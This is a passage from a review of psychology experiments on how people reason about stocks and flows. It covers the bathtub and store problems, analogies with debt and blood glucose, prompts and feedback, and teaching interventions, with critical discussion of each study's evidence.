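The medical students did better overall, but medical knowledge probably doesn't explain why. Across the four medical problems, 15% of them were right, compared with 5% of the other students. On the two general problems, 57% and 28% were right, so their lead in percentage points was larger where their training mattered less. Their scores were also unrelated to how long they had studied medicine. They may have been better at such problems, or had better conditions, because they worked online while the others filled in a paper form at a student centre in return for a candy bar. The medical students averaged only a year and a half of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether experienced doctors would do better.

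With the same graph, medical students' scores ranged from 6% to 69% depending on the story. This may be because the easier stories involve things that obviously add to or subtract from the stock. A person who walks into a store becomes one of the people inside, and a litre of intravenous fluid becomes a litre of fluid in the body. Insulin isn't a quantity of glucose entering or leaving the blood, so a reader has to assume that one unit of insulin removes one unit of glucose. Someone who knows more physiology might be less willing to assume this. Brunstein and colleagues didn't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why only 3% of the non-medical students solved the fluid problem.

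In *Bathtub Dynamics Revisited*, Kapmeier, Tilebein and Happach (2015) are more optimistic about stories from people's own field. They had earlier found that German business students were better at drawing a stock of online job applications than at drawing the speed of a car, which was meant as an engineering problem. To see whether engineers would show the opposite pattern, they gave the same problems to engineering students at the University of Stuttgart.

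Two of the first 22 engineering students complained that the car story was unclear, and its graph showed a car that braked constantly while accelerating. The researchers replaced it with a story about a combine harvester that takes in and ejects wheat, and tested 58 first-semester students. They scored each drawing on seven points, such as whether the stock rose at the right times. The average score was 82% with the harvester, 80% with job applications and 86% with an ordinary bathtub.

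The engineering story did no better than the bathtub, and none of the differences was statistically significant, although Kapmeier and colleagues say that these results support their hypothesis. All the students were also given the same second problem, about a company's cash. Those who had started with the harvester scored 69%, compared with 48% for those who had started with the bathtub. This gap is far larger than any difference between the stories, and it shows how much the groups could differ for reasons other than the story. The engineers did better than the earlier business students even on the business story, so general mathematical skill probably matters more than a matching story.

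More education in a field may not help either. A later article with the same main title, *Bathtub Dynamics Revisited* (2017), suggests that students may get worse at simple stock-and-flow problems as their studies progress. The 2015 Stuttgart data are mixed. First-semester students did better than more advanced students on the first problem (83% vs. 76%) but worse on the cash problem (60% vs. 67%). These were separate groups of students, not the same students tested twice.

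### Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub or a debt

Most research on stated analogies concerns climate change. In the usual task, people see a graph in which atmospheric carbon dioxide rises and then levels off, and they have to draw the emissions that would produce this path, reasoning backwards from the stock to its inflow.

In each decade, emissions equal the increase in the stock plus the amount absorbed. Suppose the atmosphere holds 770 billion tonnes of carbon at the start of a decade and 800 billion at the end, while land and oceans absorb 40 billion. Emissions must have been 30 + 40 = 70 billion tonnes. When the stock stops rising, the increase is zero, so emissions have to fall to the 40 billion tonnes absorbed. People who use the correlation heuristic draw emissions rising along with the stock.

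People who know the current flows can still break the accumulation rule. In *Risk communication on climate* (2008), Sterman reported that 84% of participants drew paths that broke it, even though they had learned that emissions were about double net removal.

Guy, Kashima, Walker and O'Neill (2013) tested the bathtub analogy. According to Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, it reduced people's overestimates of the emissions that would stabilise the atmosphere. The benefit depended on people's education and on whether they also saw graphs of the flows. Moxnes and Saysel (2009) compared several ways of informing people and, as Sewell and colleagues describe it, found that people did better if they could watch how emissions changed the stock over successive decades. Climate simulators develop this idea further. The effect of an analogy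 also depended on its content.

In *Managing our Debt*, Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013) thought that debt would be a better comparison than a bathtub. People running a bath usually decide only when to turn off the tap, whereas people with a debt decide what to spend week after week, and many know that the debt will keep growing until they stop spending more than they earn.

Newell and colleagues tested 75 students at the University of New South Wales in three groups of 25. One group got the climate task. Another got the same graphs relabelled as a debt that grew from about $600 to $945 over 21 weeks, without interest. Earnings stayed at $40 a week, and spending had reached $90 a week midway through. The students set spending for each remaining week, and a correct answer had to bring spending down to $40 by the end. The third group did the climate task but was also told that emissions were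 like spending and absorption was like earnings.

In the debt group, 13 of the 25 students made the two flows meet by the end, compared with two in the climate group and seven in the group given the climate task plus the analogy. The difference between 13 and two is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference between seven and two is much less certain, as chance would produce a gap at least this big about 14% of the time. The researchers also ran the groups one after another over four months and didn't assign students to them at random.

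### Who draws emissions falling

These counts depend on someone deciding whether a drawing is right, and averages can mislead too. If half the students draw a rising line and half a falling one, the average is a flat line that nobody drew. Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) used a statistical model to avoid both problems in *A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*. They pooled data from 202 students in six studies, including the 75 above.

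In the model, each student's ten answers come from one of four patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a flat line, or a line that rises and then suddenly drops. Emissions climb from 90 to about 160 over ten decades in the rising pattern and drop from 90 to about 40 in the falling pattern. The model estimates the probability of each pattern for each student and how common each pattern is in each version of the task. For nearly all students, one pattern had a probability above 90%.

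Rising lines were far more common than falling ones in the plain climate task. The 95% interval for the share of rising lines minus the share of falling lines was 40 to 69 percentage points in that task, −8 to 40 with the debt analogy, and −37 to 12 in the debt task itself.

The data were about 4,000 times more likely if the balance of rising and falling lines differed between the climate and debt tasks than if it was the same. They were 14 times more likely if the balance differed between the climate task with the analogy and the climate task without it than if it was the same. This is decent evidence that the analogy changes what people draw, and stronger evidence than the original 25 students per group could provide.

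But a falling line can still be wrong. Someone who lowered emissions from 90 to 50 would probably fit the falling pattern, although carbon dioxide would still be rising by 10 billion tonnes a decade. The model also compares different groups of students, so it shows how common each pattern was, not whether the analogy changed particular people's minds. Most of the comparisons still weren't randomized. One of the six studies randomly assigned students to try the climate task again with or without the analogy, but Kary and colleagues don't report its results separately.

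In a 2016 follow-up by Newell and the same colleagues, however, the debt analogy didn't improve answers to the climate problem. People in that study entered only the final level of emissions, and Kary and colleagues suggest that drawing the whole path gives people more chances to use the analogy.

An analogy also has to be close enough to be useful. In another of their studies, students read about how air flows into and out of an inflatable jumping castle, then got a hint that the story was relevant to the climate problem. They did no better than students who had read an unrelated logic puzzle. A jumping castle has a stock with an inflow and an outflow, but few people have had to manage one.

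### Good stocks and bad stocks

The debt task may work because people already think of debt as bad, which has little to do with accumulation. Someone who thinks "debt is bad, so spend less" will draw spending falling, which is the right direction, without knowing how spending and debt are related. Psychologists call the goodness or badness that people see in something its valence. The valence hypothesis is that people do better when they already think of the correct change as good.

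Newell and colleagues' 2016 follow-up compared debt with savings and found a hint of this. In the savings version, savings grew and then levelled off, so the correct answer was to reduce earnings until they matched spending. People did worse on this version than on the debt version, although the structure and numbers were the same. Reducing earnings sounds like a bad idea, even when the question asks what would make savings stop growing.

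The familiar idea of living within one's income probably contributes to the success of the debt task, because valence alone is unlikely to explain it. Valence can explain why people drew spending falling, but not why 13 of 25 students brought it down to exactly the level of earnings. Most people presumably think of carbon dioxide emissions as bad too, yet most students drew them rising.

Gonzalez, Sanchez-Segura and colleagues (2018), in *Valence Matters in Judgments of Stock Accumulation in Blood Glucose Control*, tested the hypothesis on 399 people recruited online, using blood glucose because it can be dangerously high or low. Participants saw a graph in which a diabetic person's glucose rose or fell and then levelled off. In some versions, soda added sugar at a fixed rate, and participants set the final rate at which insulin removed it. In others, the insulin rate was fixed and participants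 set the final soda rate. Glucose levels off only when sugar enters as fast as it leaves, so the correct setting always equalled the fixed rate.

Each participant solved one problem, watched a five- or six-minute video, and then solved a second problem in which they controlled the other flow. Rates in the table are in milligrams per decilitre per 10 minutes. The last two columns give the share of people who got each problem exactly right when it came before the video and when it came after.

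| Glucose | Flow to set | Correct rate | Average answer before video | Right before video | Right after video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Insulin | 50 | 64 | 21% | 22% |
| Rising | Soda | 100 | 88 | 9% | 23% |
| Falling | Insulin | 60 | 79 | 17% | 28% |
| Falling | Soda | 120 | 59 | 9% | 9% |

Before the video, people on average set insulin too high and soda too low, as they would if they thought of insulin as good for diabetics and soda as bad. The largest error was in the last problem, where the patient's glucose was falling and the correct answer was to drink more soda. The average answer added sugar only half as fast as insulin removed it, so glucose would have kept falling. Seeing soda as bad and relying on the correlation heuristic would both lead people to choose too little soda in this problem.

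These averages are weaker evidence for valence than they look. The slider ran from 0 to 200, so random choices would average 100, which is 40 or 50 too high for the insulin problems and either correct or 20 too low for the soda problems. Random guessing could produce much of the overshooting with insulin. It can't explain why people were 61 too low in the last problem, which is the best evidence that they were reluctant to add sugar. But even that result could reflect a difference in how people treat inflows and outflows, because soda was always the inflow and insulin always the outflow. Testing a harmful outflow or a beneficial inflow would separate this explanation from valence.

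The video also used a simulated water tank as an analogy for the body. A narrator changed one of the tank's flows every ten minutes until the water reached a target level, and explained after each step why the level had gone up or down.

The share of correct answers rose from 14% before the video to about 21% after it. The table compares answers to the same problem, which is the fairest way to judge the gain because who got each problem first was random. Two of the problems show a gain of 11 to 15 points. The other two show none, including the one people found hardest, in which glucose was falling and they had to add soda. Since everyone watched a video, practice on the first problem may account for some or all of the improvement.

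Gonzalez and colleagues recommend framing problems so that people's intuitions lead them to the correct answer. This could be useful in a public campaign with a single message, such as cutting emissions. But someone who already knows the answer has to choose the frame, and the frame could do harm if circumstances change. For example, a patient who has learned only that sugar is bad will be poorly prepared for low blood glucose.

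### Comparing two problems

People might learn more from finding the likeness between two situations themselves than from being told about it in an analogy, because they have to separate what matters from the details of each story. In earlier research on negotiation, people who compared two cases were three times as likely to use the strategy from those cases in a new negotiation. Gonzalez and Wong (2011) tried the same approach with accumulation in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*.

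Researchers have distinguished two kinds of similarity between problems. Problems have behavioural similarity if their stocks follow the same path, such as rising to a peak and then falling below the starting level. They have surface similarity if their graphs look alike, with the same number of time periods and similar values. People can infer something about how a stock will move only from behavioural similarity.

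In each of two experiments, participants first worked through one problem about a water tank and one about a bank account. The instructions stated when the inflow was larger than the outflow, that the stock rose during that time, and when it was highest and lowest. Participants sketched the stock, then wrote down what the two problems had in common and looked for a general principle. Participants received the store problem after the experimenter had collected their papers.

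The first experiment had 63 participants, and the tank and bank problems had identical graphs. The second had 83, and their graphs could differ from each other as well as from the store graph. The table shows how many participants then solved the store problem, grouped by what the earlier problems had in common with it.

| Shared with the store problem | Fullest, first experiment | Emptiest, first experiment | Fullest, second experiment | Emptiest, second experiment |
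|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the stock and appearance | 75% | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| Path of the stock only | 50% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Appearance only | 39% | 33% | 62% | 71% |
| Neither | 46% | 46% | 60% | 40% |

People did best when the problems shared both the path and the appearance. But these participants had just studied the store graph under two other names and been told in the instructions when the stock was highest and lowest, so they could have succeeded by remembering the answers. Gonzalez and Wong acknowledge that the result of their first experiment may be a practice effect.

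A similar shortcut might explain why appearance alone seemed to help people find the emptiest minute in the second experiment. One of the two graphs in that group showed a stock that fell steadily for 30 minutes and was lowest at minute 30, which was also the correct answer for the store.

The best test of transfer compares people who studied problems with the same path as the store problem but a different appearance to people who studied problems that had nothing in common with it. Across both experiments, 54% of the first group and 55% of the second found the minute when the store was fullest, and 54% and 42% found the minute when it was emptiest. With about 35 people in each group, the 95% intervals for these differences extend roughly 24 points either way, so the experiments provide little evidence of a benefit but don't rule out a moderate one.

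Gonzalez and Wong draw a more hopeful conclusion from the people who had sketched the stock incorrectly. In the first experiment, 38% of participants drew both stocks wrong, even though the instructions told them when each one rose and fell. Across the two experiments, 61% of people with wrong sketches found the fullest minute if the problems they had compared shared the store's path, and 23% if they didn't. For the emptiest minute, the figures were 74% and 27%. People who had sketched the stock correctly didn't benefit in this way.

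If this is right, comparison helps the people who need it most. The pattern appeared in both experiments, so it is less likely to be luck, but it rests on only 49 people. About half of those who had compared problems with the store's path had also seen its exact graph, so some may have remembered the answers. The groups also sketched different stocks, and people who fail at one sketch may not be comparable to those who fail at another.

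Every group compared two problems, so the experiments can show which problems are worth comparing but not whether comparing them works better than studying them separately. Participants also got the store problem immediately afterwards, and Gonzalez and Wong left open whether any gain would last a week.

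## Incentives, feedback and prompts to think

Incentives, feedback and prompts to think are meant to change how people approach a stock-and-flow problem, whereas new displays and analogies change the problem itself. Incentives give people a reason to concentrate, feedback shows them when they are wrong, and prompts encourage them to slow down. Because none of these explains how stocks accumulate, they can work only if people already know the accumulation rule, or can work it out, but fail to use it.

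The assumption is plausible because most adults know the rule in its simplest form, and someone who spends a few minutes on a puzzle may settle for the first answer that looks right. If that is the main problem, people should improve quickly once they have a reason to think. People who don't know the rule should keep failing however hard they try, unless they guess correctly. The experiments found people of both kinds, which is probably why most of these aids help a little and none solves the problem.

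### A reason to try harder

People tend to think harder when they expect someone to examine their answers. Cronin and Gonzalez applied this idea to 81 students at a private North American university. They told some of the students that the researchers would personally inspect their answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools. Each student got either the store problem or the same graph relabelled as a checking account.

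With the store, 33% of the students who expected scrutiny found when the stock was highest, compared with 41% of the others. With the checking account, the figures were 43% and 32%. The differences point in opposite directions, as chance would produce if scrutiny had no effect. Cronin and Gonzalez wondered whether their instruction had made anyone think harder, though persuasion researchers have often used it successfully. Every student finished in under ten minutes, so the instruction can't have kept anyone working for long.

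In their third experiment, Cronin and colleagues offered a more tangible reward, the chance to leave early. They gave 69 undergraduates at George Mason University's business school a 30-minute store graph and up to an hour to answer the usual four questions. The 32 students in the incentive group could leave as soon as all four answers were right. People rarely need more than ten minutes for the problem, so a correct first attempt would save them most of the hour. The other 37 just answered the questions.

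On their first attempt, 16% of the incentive group found the fullest minute and 13% found the emptiest, compared with 19% and 22% of the other group. The 95% interval for the incentive's effect runs from −21 to 15 percentage points for the fullest minute and from −27 to 8 for the emptiest, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is very unlikely.

However, the reward may have encouraged quick guesses instead of careful thought, because students who were keen to leave could try again after a wrong answer. Paying people for a correct first answer would be a better test. Even so, it would be surprising for both incentives to fail if carelessness were the main cause of the errors.

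### Telling people that they are wrong

People often trust their first impression until someone tells them it is wrong. In the same experiment, the students in the incentive group took their papers to the experimenter, who marked the wrong answers without explanation. The students then retried the same graph until they had everything right or the hour was up.

Of the 27 students who misidentified the fullest minute, only four corrected their answer on the second attempt, as did four of the 28 who misidentified the emptiest minute. Both success rates are about the same as on the first attempt, so learning that they had made a mistake didn't immediately help the students find it.

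More of them succeeded as they kept trying. The table shows the share who had found each answer by each attempt. For comparison, the last column gives the share who would succeed by guessing at random, without repeating a guess, among the eight most obvious answers. These are the first minute, the last minute, the peaks of the two lines, the two widest gaps, the crossing point and "cannot be determined".

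| Attempt | Fullest minute | Emptiest minute | Guessing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 66% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 72% | 63% |
| 6 | 72% | 81% | 75% |
| 7 | 81% | 84% | 88% |

After six retries the scores levelled off at 81% and 84%. Six students never found the fullest minute and five never found the emptiest.

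Students could have reached their fairly high final scores largely by elimination. The main exception is the third attempt, when nine of the 23 students who still had the fullest minute wrong got it right. Guessing would have produced about four correct answers. Perhaps some of these students had run out of obvious answers and started to count, which would mean that a minority could work out the answer once they had to. Testing students on a second graph would have shown whether they had learned anything beyond the answers to the first.

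Aşık and Doğança Küçük (2021), in *Metacognition in action as a possible explanation for stock-flow failure*, looked more closely at how people respond to this kind of feedback. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, for example by making a plan and noticing when it isn't working. The researchers asked 40 undergraduates in mathematics education at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul to think aloud while they solved the store problem and then a bathtub drawing problem. If an answer was wrong, the researchers told the student only that and let them try again.

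Six of the 40 students answered all four store questions correctly at the first attempt, and 8 of the other 34 did so after feedback. The bathtub problem was easier, with 20 students succeeding at the first attempt and 7 of the other 20 after feedback. These second-attempt success rates were somewhat higher than in Cronin and colleagues' experiment, but most students who failed at first failed again.

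The recordings help to explain why. On the store problem, eight students based their plans on only one of the flows. Another 21 compared the two flows, typically by looking for the minute with the biggest difference, which is consistent with the correlation heuristic. The remaining 11 planned to add up the differences over time or compare the areas between the lines, and nine of them solved the problem. Some students dropped a poor initial plan when they noticed where the lines crossed.

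Of the 40 students, 36 made no attempt to check their answers on the store problem, and 24 made no attempt on the bathtub problem.

The students who corrected their answers after feedback had another approach to try. They asked themselves whether they should add up the differences minute by minute, or whether they had paid too much attention to the peaks. Many of the others repeated the same steps, or looked for slips in their arithmetic or drawing without reconsidering the question. Some suspected that they were wrong but couldn't think of anything else to do, and one said, "I know the answer is not correct, but this is my answer."

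Aşık and Doğança Küçük suggest that poor planning, monitoring and checking contribute to stock-flow failure, and that researchers should test whether training in these skills reduces it. Their evidence can't separate these skills from knowing how stocks accumulate. A plan to add up the differences between inflow and outflow earned the highest score for planning, but only someone who knows that these differences accumulate would make such a plan.

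Checking an answer also depends on knowing the rule that a stock rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow. Suppose someone has picked the minute when entries most exceeded exits as the moment when the store was fullest. If they know the rule, they can see from the next minute, when more people are still entering than leaving, that the store is still filling. If they believe that the stock follows the net flow, they will see nothing wrong. A prompt to check would probably help only people who know the rule.

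### Counting the people first

In their fourth experiment, Cronin and colleagues tested more directly whether people have knowledge they don't use. They gave 37 George Mason undergraduates a warm-up problem about a store that started empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute. The students had to write down how many people were in the store at each of five minutes. The researchers hoped this would remind them how a stock accumulates before they answered the standard questions about another five-minute graph.

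The correct answer to the warm-up is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 students got it wrong. Most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow. It is unlikely that most of the errors came from misreading the question as how many people the store gained each minute, because none of the 18 found the fullest minute on the next graph and only one found the emptiest. The simplest explanation is that these students didn't know the rule, in which case a prompt to use it would not have helped them.

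The other 19 students could accumulate a flow when asked. Ten of them then found the fullest minute and 13 found the emptiest. The rest failed on a problem that required only what they had just done, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it.

Overall, 27% of the students found the fullest minute and 38% found the emptiest. In an earlier group of 37 students from the same university who had no warm-up, the figures were 8% and 16%. Gaps this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the two groups took part in different semesters, so the evidence that the warm-up worked is only moderate.

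If the warm-up did work, it may have helped some students a lot. Suppose that about 19 students in the earlier group, which had no warm-up, also knew the rule, and that they gave all of that group's correct answers. Then among students who knew the rule, about 16% found the fullest minute without a warm-up, compared with 53% with one. For the emptiest minute, the figures would be 32% and 68%. A prompt could therefore have a large effect on people who know the rule but raise the average only modestly, because it does nothing for everyone else.

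People may also fail to use what they know because they wrongly think they need a missing number. *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (Fischer, 2015) describes an experiment with 170 people in which some versions of the problem stated the initial stock, such as "At the beginning, 32 customers are inside the store". When the flows were given as a written list, adding this sentence raised the success rate from 40% to 80%.

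Fischer concludes that the standard problem leads people to calculate when they should be looking for the pattern. The result also shows that many people can accumulate flows correctly once they have a starting number. The warm-up problem also gave students a starting number, but about half still failed it, so the share of people who don't know how to accumulate flows probably varies a lot between groups.

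### Prompts to think analytically

Psychologists often distinguish between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The widest gap on a line graph is the kind of answer people would give when using System 1, so prompting them to use System 2 might help them reject it.

Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan tested this idea in *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* by having some of their 400 participants answer an analytical question just before the store problem. These participants were significantly more likely to answer the stock questions correctly.

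The effect appeared again in their follow-up, *The Dual-Process Theory and Understanding of Stocks and Flows* (2016), where analytical questions roughly doubled the likelihood of a correct answer. This is a substantial gain from a low starting point. In Gonzalez and colleagues' online sample, 18% identified the minute when the stock was highest without help. If a prompt doubled that share to 36%, almost two-thirds would still fail.

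The follow-up also tried three other prompts. One group had to justify their answers, another was warned that the problem was difficult, and the third read about cognitive biases and the role of analytical thinking. Only the warning produced a statistically significant improvement. This doesn't prove that it works better than the other two, since a result can fall just short of significance by chance. It might work better because a warning makes people doubt an answer that comes to mind too easily, whereas people asked to justify a wrong answer can do so with a plausible but wrong rule, such as "the store is fullest when the most people are being added".

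The people who benefited from an analytical question or a warning must already have been able to work out the answer, unless the prompt taught them something about stocks. Slower thinking helps people who can find the rule when they look for it, but others may just apply the correlation heuristic more carefully.

People who habitually think analytically also do better on stock-and-flow problems than people who rely on intuition, according to *How analytic reasoning style and global thinking relate to understanding stocks*. This is weaker evidence that prompts help than the experiments are, because analytical thinkers may have studied more mathematics, and a short prompt can't replace the years of practice behind a habit.

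### Looking at the whole pattern

Careful thinking may not help much if people concentrate on the wrong part of the graph. When people look at a large letter H made of small letter S's, psychologists call attending to the H global processing and attending to the S's local processing. On the store graph, someone processing locally looks at single minutes, such as the peaks, while someone processing globally sees that more people enter than leave in the first part and more leave than enter in the second.

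(Some researchers call local processing "analytic", because it breaks a whole into parts. This has little to do with the slow, deliberate thinking that an analytical prompt is meant to encourage. A person can think slowly and carefully about the pattern as a whole.)

Fischer argues that global processing should help because a stock's behaviour depends on how its flows relate to each other. A pond can lose fish even while reproduction is increasing, if fishing removes more fish than are born. Someone who looks only at reproduction will misjudge how the stock is changing. *GLOMOsys* proposes that people who have processed one task globally or locally tend to process the next task the same way. If so, a short exercise with letters or pictures could change how people read a graph of flows.

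Fischer and Gonzalez (2016) tested both an exercise of this kind and a new, global version of the store problem, whose questions concerned the behaviour of the whole system. According to Aşık and Doğança Küçük, people made fewer errors when both the exercise and the problem were global. In Kapmeier's (2015) *The more you see the less you "get"*, 148 students of psychology, geography and business solved an environmental problem with the same structure as the store problem, in a format that directed their attention either to the whole system or to its parts. The global format also improved their answers, more so when the data were shown as numbers than as a graph, perhaps because people tend to go through a list of numbers one minute at a time, while a graph already shows them the overall pattern.

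*How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?* reports a larger test, with two experiments and 353 students, that only partly supported the hypothesis. The global format helped if the researchers maintained it rigorously throughout the task. The benefit seems to depend on continued guidance, so a quick exercise may not help people who are then left to read ordinary graphs.

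It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from a different way of thinking. As with the verbal problems, questions about the overall trend may just be easier because they require less precise answers. The letter exercise avoids this difficulty because it leaves the stock problem unchanged. An experiment that varied only the exercise would show whether people know more than they use. So far, though, the clearest gains have come from changing the problem itself.

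### Describing the graph before answering

Another way to stop people from hastily choosing a peak is to delay the question. Students sometimes solve mathematics and economics problems better if they first explore the given information without aiming for a particular answer. Roeder (2017), in *The Attempt to Boost Stock Flow Performance*, tried this general problem-solving strategy on stocks and flows. People using it first saw only the graph and said what information they could get from it, while those using the conventional strategy got the graph and the question together.

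Roeder tested 20 people at the Chemnitz University of Technology, most of them psychology students. All thought aloud while solving four bathtub drawing problems and then a hotel version of the store problem. The general-strategy group described the graph first on only two of the drawing problems, and Roeder hoped they would keep doing so without a reminder.

On the drawing problems, the general-strategy group earned 74.5% of the available points and the conventional group 64.5%. Chance would produce a gap at least this large 43% of the time. On the hotel problem, three of the ten people in the general-strategy group and four of the ten in the conventional group found when the hotel was fullest and emptiest, so there was no sign that the strategy carried over.

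Most of the difference on the drawings came from the women, who scored 54.5% with the general strategy and 36.5% without it. The men scored above 90% with either strategy, so they had little room to improve. Roeder thinks the general strategy may help people who find the problems hard. But each group had only five women, so the 18-point gap is very weak evidence, and none of the ten women solved the hotel problem.

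The average drawing score across both groups was 69.5%, compared with 28% to 48% in similar experiments. Roeder suggests that thinking aloud may have made people take longer, and that an experimenter's presence may have made them more eager to do well. If thinking aloud does help, it would be a very easy aid to use. But the hotel scores were no better than usual, and Roeder reports that Korzilius and colleagues found no difference on a similar problem between 50 people who thought aloud and 65 who answered in writing.

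Group discussion may be more useful than talking to oneself. In the most successful treatment in *Rethinking intuition of accumulation principles*, groups considered future scenarios and had to agree on a graph before each member took a test alone. In that test, 75.9% of participants showed a sound understanding of accumulation, and 93.1% drew a path for carbon emissions that reversed the current rise.

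These scores are much higher than those from any individual prompt, but they may overstate the benefit, because the best result among several treatments is often partly due to luck. The treatment also combined scenarios with discussion and pressure to agree, so any of these could have made the difference. Unlike a warning or an incentive, discussion can supply knowledge people don't have. Someone who expects carbon dioxide to fall as soon as emissions do may have to defend that view to a person who knows better, and may learn the rule from the argument. Lessons that combine prompts with worked examples supply that knowledge more reliably, since they don't depend on who is in the group.

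## Teaching the rules of accumulation

Teaching is the obvious remedy for people who don't know how a stock accumulates, because incentives and warnings can't give them the rule. Some students in Cronin and colleagues' warm-up problem didn't know it, and wrote down the same number of people for every minute while the store was filling.

Experiments on teaching the rules of accumulation are fairly encouraging. In the two strongest studies, courses lasting weeks or months cut errors by about half. Less than an hour of guided exercises can also help with simple problems. There is much less evidence that people remember what they learned years later or use it outside the classroom. Other findings give reasons to doubt that teaching will work. All the MIT graduate students who took the 30-minute store problem had studied calculus, in which accumulation is a central idea, and most still got it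 wrong. People also find it hard to apply what they learn in one subject to another, and statistics courses do surprisingly little to cure common mistakes about probability.

### What a lesson covers

In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (2010), Sterman describes an introductory course he taught at MIT. One exercise lists 15 quantities and asks students to classify each as a stock or a flow and give its units. An inventory of beer is a stock, in cases, while the rate at which customers order beer is a flow, in cases per week. Units are a good guide to the type, and more reliable than names. A factory's "defect rate", for example, is a stock in this course because it describes the state of the factory at a moment in time, in defective parts per million.

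Once students know which quantity is the stock, they work out whether it is rising or falling from the sign of the net flow, and how fast from its size. For example, in an exercise from Phuah's *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow* (2010), a supermarket has 20 people inside and three leave every minute, while the number entering each minute falls steadily from seven to three.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | People inside |
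|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 29 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 |

The net flow is positive until the last minute, so the number of people rises. Because the net flow shrinks, the rise slows and then stops. The correct drawing is a curve that climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Someone who copies the inflow will draw a falling line, and someone who considers only the direction of change will draw a straight rising one.

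The last step is to compare areas. Here the area between the two lines is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, which means the supermarket gained 10 people. If it then lost 12 people, it would be emptiest at the end, but if it lost only 8, it would be emptiest at the start. Gonzalez and colleagues' online participants could already compare areas like these, so they needed a lesson to teach them what the areas mean.

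Sterman's students also built computer models in which a stock affects its own flows. In one, a government owes $2.5 trillion, collects $900 billion a year in taxes and spends the same amount on programmes. It also pays 7% interest on its debt, so it starts with a deficit of $175 billion. Each deficit adds to the debt, which raises the interest and therefore the next deficit. The deficit doubles about every ten years, even though taxes and programme spending never change.

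Another model covers the factory's defects. The factory starts with 1,500 defects per million, and new problems add 250 a year. Engineers take an average of nine months to eliminate a defect, so if the level is D, they remove D/0.75 a year. The level stops falling when they remove defects as fast as new ones appear:

D / 0.75 = 250, so D = 187.5

The engineers won't get below about 188 defects per million, however long they continue, unless they work faster or fewer new problems arise. Students who believe that a stock keeps falling as long as someone works to reduce it can discover their mistake by running the model.

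### A 90-minute lesson

Kainz and Ossimitz (2002), in *Can Students Learn Stock-Flow-Thinking?*, tested whether a single lesson would help. They gave five problems to 94 business students taking a statistics course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Four weeks later, the students had a 90-minute lesson on the properties of stocks and flows, common errors and everyday examples. After another four weeks, 64 of them worked on five similar problems with different stories.

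The table shows the results for four of the problems. The first three rows give the share of students who answered correctly, and the last gives their average score.

| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the inflow from a written description | 3% | 31% |
| Find when the stock was highest, using a table | 56% | 80% |
| Find when the stock was highest, using a graph | 14% | 67% |
| Draw the water in a tub from a graph of its flows | 36% | 54% |

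On the first problem, students read about rainwater running into a barrel and had to draw the inflow. Before the lesson, 97% drew the amount of water in the barrel instead. Nearly half of the students drew that amount correctly, so they could accumulate a flow described in words, but they didn't realise the question was about the flow. On the graph problem, 63% chose the time of the largest net inflow before the lesson, and 25% did afterwards.

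These are large gains for 90 minutes of teaching, especially after a four-week delay, but the students started from a low level. Sterman points out that MIT students averaged 83% on the same bathtub problem without any lesson.

Sterman's suspicion that dropout explains some of the improvement is too strong. The 30 students who left may have been the weakest, but Kainz and Ossimitz calculated the earlier scores from the same 64 students who took the later test, so losing weak students would have raised both sets of scores. Dropout could exaggerate the gain only if students who learned a lot were more likely to return than students who learned little. That is possible, but the tendency would have to be strong to produce a rise from 14% to 67%.

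A more serious problem is that every student got the same problems in the same order. The graph problem was about a parking lot before the lesson and a hospital after it, so the second version may have been easier. The table problem used the same two sets of numbers in the opposite order, with the hospital before the lesson and the parking lot after it. If the hospital numbers were easier, they would have inflated the gain on the graph problem and reduced the gain on the table problem. The average of the two gains, about 38 points, should be roughly free of this bias.

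The experiment had no comparison group, so some of those 38 points may come from practice or from the statistics course, which could have made the students better at reading graphs. It is good evidence that students improved over two months, but weaker evidence that the lesson caused the improvement.

### Guided questions or a running total

Phuah tested two ways of teaching people to draw a stock against a comparison group. The 53 participants, all social science undergraduates at the University of Bergen in Norway, did three drawing problems about a supermarket, then three more in which the flows were upside-down versions of the earlier ones. Phuah randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in what happened between the two sets of problems.

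One group answered guided questions about each graph they had just seen. They said which flow was larger, whether the number of people would rise or fall, and whether that change would speed up, slow down, or stay constant. Then they drew the path the number would take. An experimenter checked each drawing and corrected it if necessary before they went on.

Another group got the same patterns as numbers, as in the supermarket table above, then calculated running totals and plotted how many people were inside after each minute. An experimenter showed them where their earlier drawings disagreed with their calculations, and they were asked to explain why the stock should behave as it did. Phuah hoped people would take a contradiction more seriously if they had produced both sides of it themselves. The third group got no teaching.

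| Group | Students | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 16 | 17% | 25% |
| Running total | 16 | 21% | 46% |
| Guided questions | 14 | 19% | 69% |

The guided group improved significantly more than the untaught group, but the running-total group did not. The groups were too small to show that guided questions are the better method. In the final scores, the 95% interval for the guided group's lead over the running-total group was about −3 to 50 percentage points. The interval for the running-total group's lead over the untaught group was about −4 to 45, so the running-total method may well help too. Phuah also excluded five people from the running-total group because helpers had made mistakes with the procedure.

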